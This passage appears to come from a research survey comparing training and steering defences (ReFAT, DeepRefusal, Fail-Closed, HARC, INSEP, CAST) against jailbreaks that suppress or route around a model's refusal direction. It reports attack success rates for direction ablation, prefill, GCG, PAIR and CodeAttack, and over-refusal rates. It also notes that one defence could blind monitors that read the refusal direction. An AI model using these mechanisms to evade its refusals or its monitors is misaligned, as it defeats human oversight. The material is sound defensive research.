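| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Same refusals, direction left in place | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
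| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

ReFAT's improvement came from removing the refusal direction during training, since refusal examples alone had almost no effect. Its remaining failures included suffixes that led the model to answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the direction did not cover these cases because they had computed it from standard English requests.

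Other teams have had trouble reproducing ReFAT. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* left it out of its comparisons for that reason. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained eight models with it. In Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the average harm score after removal of the refusal direction from 0.80 to only 0.73, and raised the score under prefill attacks from 0.10 to 0.53. They were promoting a rival defence, and this isn't a strict replication because they used ReFAT's default settings on a model that the original study hadn't included.

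### DeepRefusal adds harmful openings

DeepRefusal, the method of Xie and colleagues, computes the refusal direction once before training, then removes it from randomly chosen activations during training. It selects each layer with probability p, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability. At their preferred setting of 0.5, the method removes the direction from a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. The model must therefore rebuild its refusal from partly damaged activations, at many layers and at many points in the answer. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal, as in Qi and colleagues' training against forced openings.

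The full method cut attack success by about 95% on average across four models and six attacks, with two clear exceptions. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, down from 86.5%, and ablating the refusal direction still worked on 36.9% of requests in Llama-2-7B.

The most informative results come from training Llama-3-8B with only one of the two ingredients.

| Training | Direction ablated | Prefill | GCG | CodeAttack |
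|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% | 24.0% | 87.1% |
| Harmful openings only | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Direction removal only | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

A model can thus learn to refuse without the refusal direction and remain almost as vulnerable to a forced opening as before. It can also learn to recover from a forced opening while still depending on the direction. Stopping GCG took both kinds of training, which is surprising if suffixes work only by lowering the refusal signal. GCG optimises for a first phrase that agrees to the request, so a suffix that can no longer suppress the signal might still succeed by getting the model to start answering. The increase in GCG's success rate from 24% to 50% is odd, but removing the direction probably didn't cause it, because ordinary refusal training on the same data raised the rate even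 further, to 62%.

Over-refusal rises when training removes the direction more often. Llama-3-8B refused 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous after training with harmful openings but no removal, 28.5% when training removed the direction half the time (p = 0.5), and 49.5% when it always did (p = 1).

Recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, worked much worse in this setting. Ablation attacks succeeded on 75.8% of requests and prefilling attacks on 76.2%. Xie and colleagues found the recomputed directions unstable, which may also help explain why ReFAT has been hard to reproduce.

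### Fail-Closed training removes every direction it has found

*Fail-Closed Alignment* starts from the worry that a model trained to do without one direction may simply come to depend on another. Its name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a broken part leads it to deny access instead of granting it. The training runs in rounds:

1. Search the current model for a direction whose removal ends refusal. The search uses the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues, starting from the difference of means.
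2. Add this direction to those from earlier rounds, and remove all of them from the activations of harmful prompts at every layer and token.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse under that removal, while keeping its word predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Start the next round with the retrained model.

To remove several directions at once, the method builds a matrix Q whose columns have unit length, are at right angles, and span all the directions found so far:

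x′ = x − Q Qᵀ x

With a single direction, this is ordinary directional ablation. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that best resists attacks on 50 separate requests.

Across six attacks and five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods. The low rates are more convincing because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR optimised their prompts directly against each retrained model. The margin over the next best method, LAT, was not statistically significant. The larger advantage is in usefulness. The retrained models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts on average, compared with at most 77.8% for the other methods and about 95% for the original models. Everyday requests make up half of that average. On the 50 harmless prompts worded to sound dangerous, retraining reduced compliance from about 92% to 80%.

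In the retrained Llama-3-8B, GCG weakened the first five learned directions only slightly, while AutoDAN and PAIR more than halved the first two and weakened the others less. The attacks weakened all five directions and eliminated none, which is a more exact description than the study's conclusion that no attack suppresses all the directions at once. The attacks nearly always failed on this model, so the figures mostly come from unsuccessful jailbreaks.

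The surviving directions do not fully explain the retrained model's robustness. The last five of the ten learned directions barely activate on any prompt, and when the researchers removed all ten, the rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. The model can therefore refuse using a mechanism that the search did not find, which the researchers suggest may be nonlinear. In a comparison version, each training round removed only the newest direction, and removing all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%. Removing the earlier directions as well during training evidently forces the model to develop a way to refuse that does not depend on them.

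### HARC strengthens both signals

*HARC* makes a different bet. It assumes that an attack usually leaves either the harmfulness or the refusal signal standing, somewhere in the prompt or the answer, and it trains the two to rise together. Let p_h be the cosine with the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and p_r the cosine with the refusal direction at a post-instruction token. On a harmful prompt, the coupling loss is

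loss = max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r)

Each term penalises a cosine below the margin m and is zero above it. On a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_h) + max(0, p_r), which penalises any positive value. The same penalties apply to the average activation over the first 32 answer tokens, using the two answer directions. Two other terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

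The name "coupling" overstates what this loss does. Its two terms are added, so nothing in the formula makes refusal depend on harmfulness, and the push on a weak refusal signal is the same whether the harmfulness signal is strong or absent. *HARC* acknowledges that the coupling is indirect and arises through repeated training, with the directions recomputed every 200 steps. The two directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers, and DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of ordinary harmful prompts.

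| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, four attacks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| PAIR success | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack success | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Over-refusal, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
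| Average capability score | 66.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

Training with the coupling loss reduced average attack success by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, with no loss of general capability and little or no increase in over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left average attack success at 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, and raised over-refusal on XSTest to 23.9% and 33.9%. However, the ordinary fine-tuning lacked the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original model's, so the coupling loss may not fully explain the low over-refusal.

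CodeAttack hardly improved, and its prompts stayed among the harmless ones. *HARC* argues that the loss can only amplify a signal that is already there, because its gradient grows with the activation's component along each direction. The formula implies the opposite. While a cosine p is below the margin, the size of the gradient with respect to the activation x is

√(1 − p²) / ‖x‖

which is largest when p is zero. A more likely reason is that the training data contained few or no requests disguised as code, so the loss never acted on them.

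### Whether a successful defence identifies the mechanism

When training a model to refuse without the refusal direction stops an attack, that shows the attack worked by suppressing the direction only if the training would have failed against attacks that work in other ways. Several results suggest that it would often stop those attacks too.

DeepRefusal cut CodeAttack's success in Llama-3-8B from 87.1% to 0.2%, although *HARC* found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to recognise the harm in CodeAttack prompts. Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction shouldn't stop an attack that never triggers that direction. The training may instead have taught the model to detect fainter signs of harm, or to refuse strange-looking code. Testing it on harmless requests in the same format would distinguish these explanations. DeepRefusal also cut the success of harmful requests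 in Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam from 20–29% to below 1% in the same model. Weak recognition of harm may also partly explain why requests in such languages succeed.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, LAT protected Llama-3-8B against GCG slightly better than ReFAT did, yet ablating the refusal direction in the LAT-trained model still produced harmful answers 45% of the time. A model can therefore resist adversarial suffixes while still depending on the refusal direction. LAT may make the direction harder for a prompt to suppress, which would be consistent with the suppression account, but the attack success rates can't show whether it does.

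*INSEP* goes further and trains the refusal direction to carry as little information as possible. It reduces the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction,

separation = (difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

while training the model to keep its refusals and its helpful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after removal of the direction was 0.05, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. If the training works as intended, the model now refuses by some other means. A monitor that reads the refusal direction would then have little left to read, so this defence could undermine that safeguard. Brugere and colleagues also argue that earlier defences protect only against the one direction they trained on. That seems too strong for DeepRefusal, which reduced the success of ablating other refusal directions, including one at right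 angles to the standard direction, from as much as 90.6% to almost nothing.

A more direct test is to add and subtract a direction associated with a defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) extracted such a direction for its own training method. In one model, adding the direction made the untrained version refuse some jailbreak prompts, but subtracting it from the trained version did not undo the defence at the strength tried. The direction is therefore at most part of what the model learned.

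### Adding refusal while the model runs

Run-time steering requires no retraining. The simplest version adds the refusal direction to every prompt, but *AlphaSteer* (2025) explains that the model may then refuse harmless questions, such as who created a cartoon character. The edits that undid role-play jailbreaks had the same problem.

One remedy is to steer the model towards refusal only when a detector finds harm. Bosco and Srinivasan did this in a state-space model, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens. They checked each prompt once with a harm probe and, if it fired, strengthened refusal throughout the answer. GCG's success rate fell from 22% to 6% on 100 prompts. This defence is suited to attacks that suppress refusal but leave the harm signal intact, and it can't help when the probe misses the harm.

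CAST, a conditional steering method that applies a refusal vector only to some prompts, did poorly in *HARC*'s comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered average attack success from 43.0% to 35.5%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.9% to 28.3% and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. Both the benefit and the side effects were smaller in Qwen.

*Centered Ablation* (2026) measured this trade-off on jailbreak templates and found that no version of the refusal direction both stopped the most attacks and caused the least over-refusal. All eight templates lowered the projection on the refusal direction, so strengthening refusal should have worked against each of them. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening refusal held three templates to 0–16% success, but one persona template still succeeded 54–69% of the time. That persona presumably does something besides lowering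 the projection, as the persona attack on Mistral seemed to.

Removing a jailbreak's direction can also weaken refusal. *Centered Ablation* computed the average shift that jailbreak templates cause and found that it pointed partly opposite to refusal, with a cosine of −0.72 in Qwen. Removing everything along that line therefore removes part of the refusal signal. At double strength, this cut Qwen's refusals of plain harmful requests from 91% to 3%. Ball and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting a fixed jailbreak vector to block jailbreaks. Because that vector points away from refusal, subtracting it pushes the model towards refusal.

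### Defences against an attack that routes around the direction

If the refusal signal is already at its normal level and the model complies anyway, run-time steering can only strengthen a signal that isn't producing refusals. A large enough increase might still force a refusal, but it would also seriously degrade responses to harmless requests. *HARC*'s loss should also do little, since it has no further effect once the cosines reach the margin.

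The prediction for ReFAT, DeepRefusal and Fail-Closed training is less clear because it depends on how the attack prevents refusal. If the attack disables whatever normally turns the signal into a refusal, a model with a second way of refusing might still refuse. If the attack outweighs refusal with a strong push towards continuing, the second way could fail too. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports middle-layer activity that survives the attack, which would be a problem for defences that only restore the signal, but not necessarily for those that build a new route to refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* describes ASGuard, which instead protects the components that an attack acts on, by rescaling the attention heads involved in jailbreaks that change a request's tense.

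Prefill attacks are the closest to a direct test of routing around the direction, since they leave every activation in the prompt untouched. DeepRefusal's training failed against them when it removed only the direction. After Fail-Closed training, most prefill attacks still succeeded against Llama-3-8B, although prompt-based attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Against both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B with the same training, prefill attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. In some models, a second route to refusal can evidently still work after a prefilled opening. But the test is imperfect, because the refusal signal often fails to form at the answer tokens.

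Among attacks that change the prompt, PAIR on Llama is the best candidate for routing around the refusal direction, because *HARC* found the direction active there. The coupling loss should therefore have been less effective against PAIR, but the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it slightly further, to 4.7%, so the result is little evidence about either direction. A cleaner experiment would use prompts that the original model complies with even though their projection onto the refusal direction is as high as that of refused prompts. It would then compare two retrained copies of the model, one trained with the direction removed and one trained with it intact.
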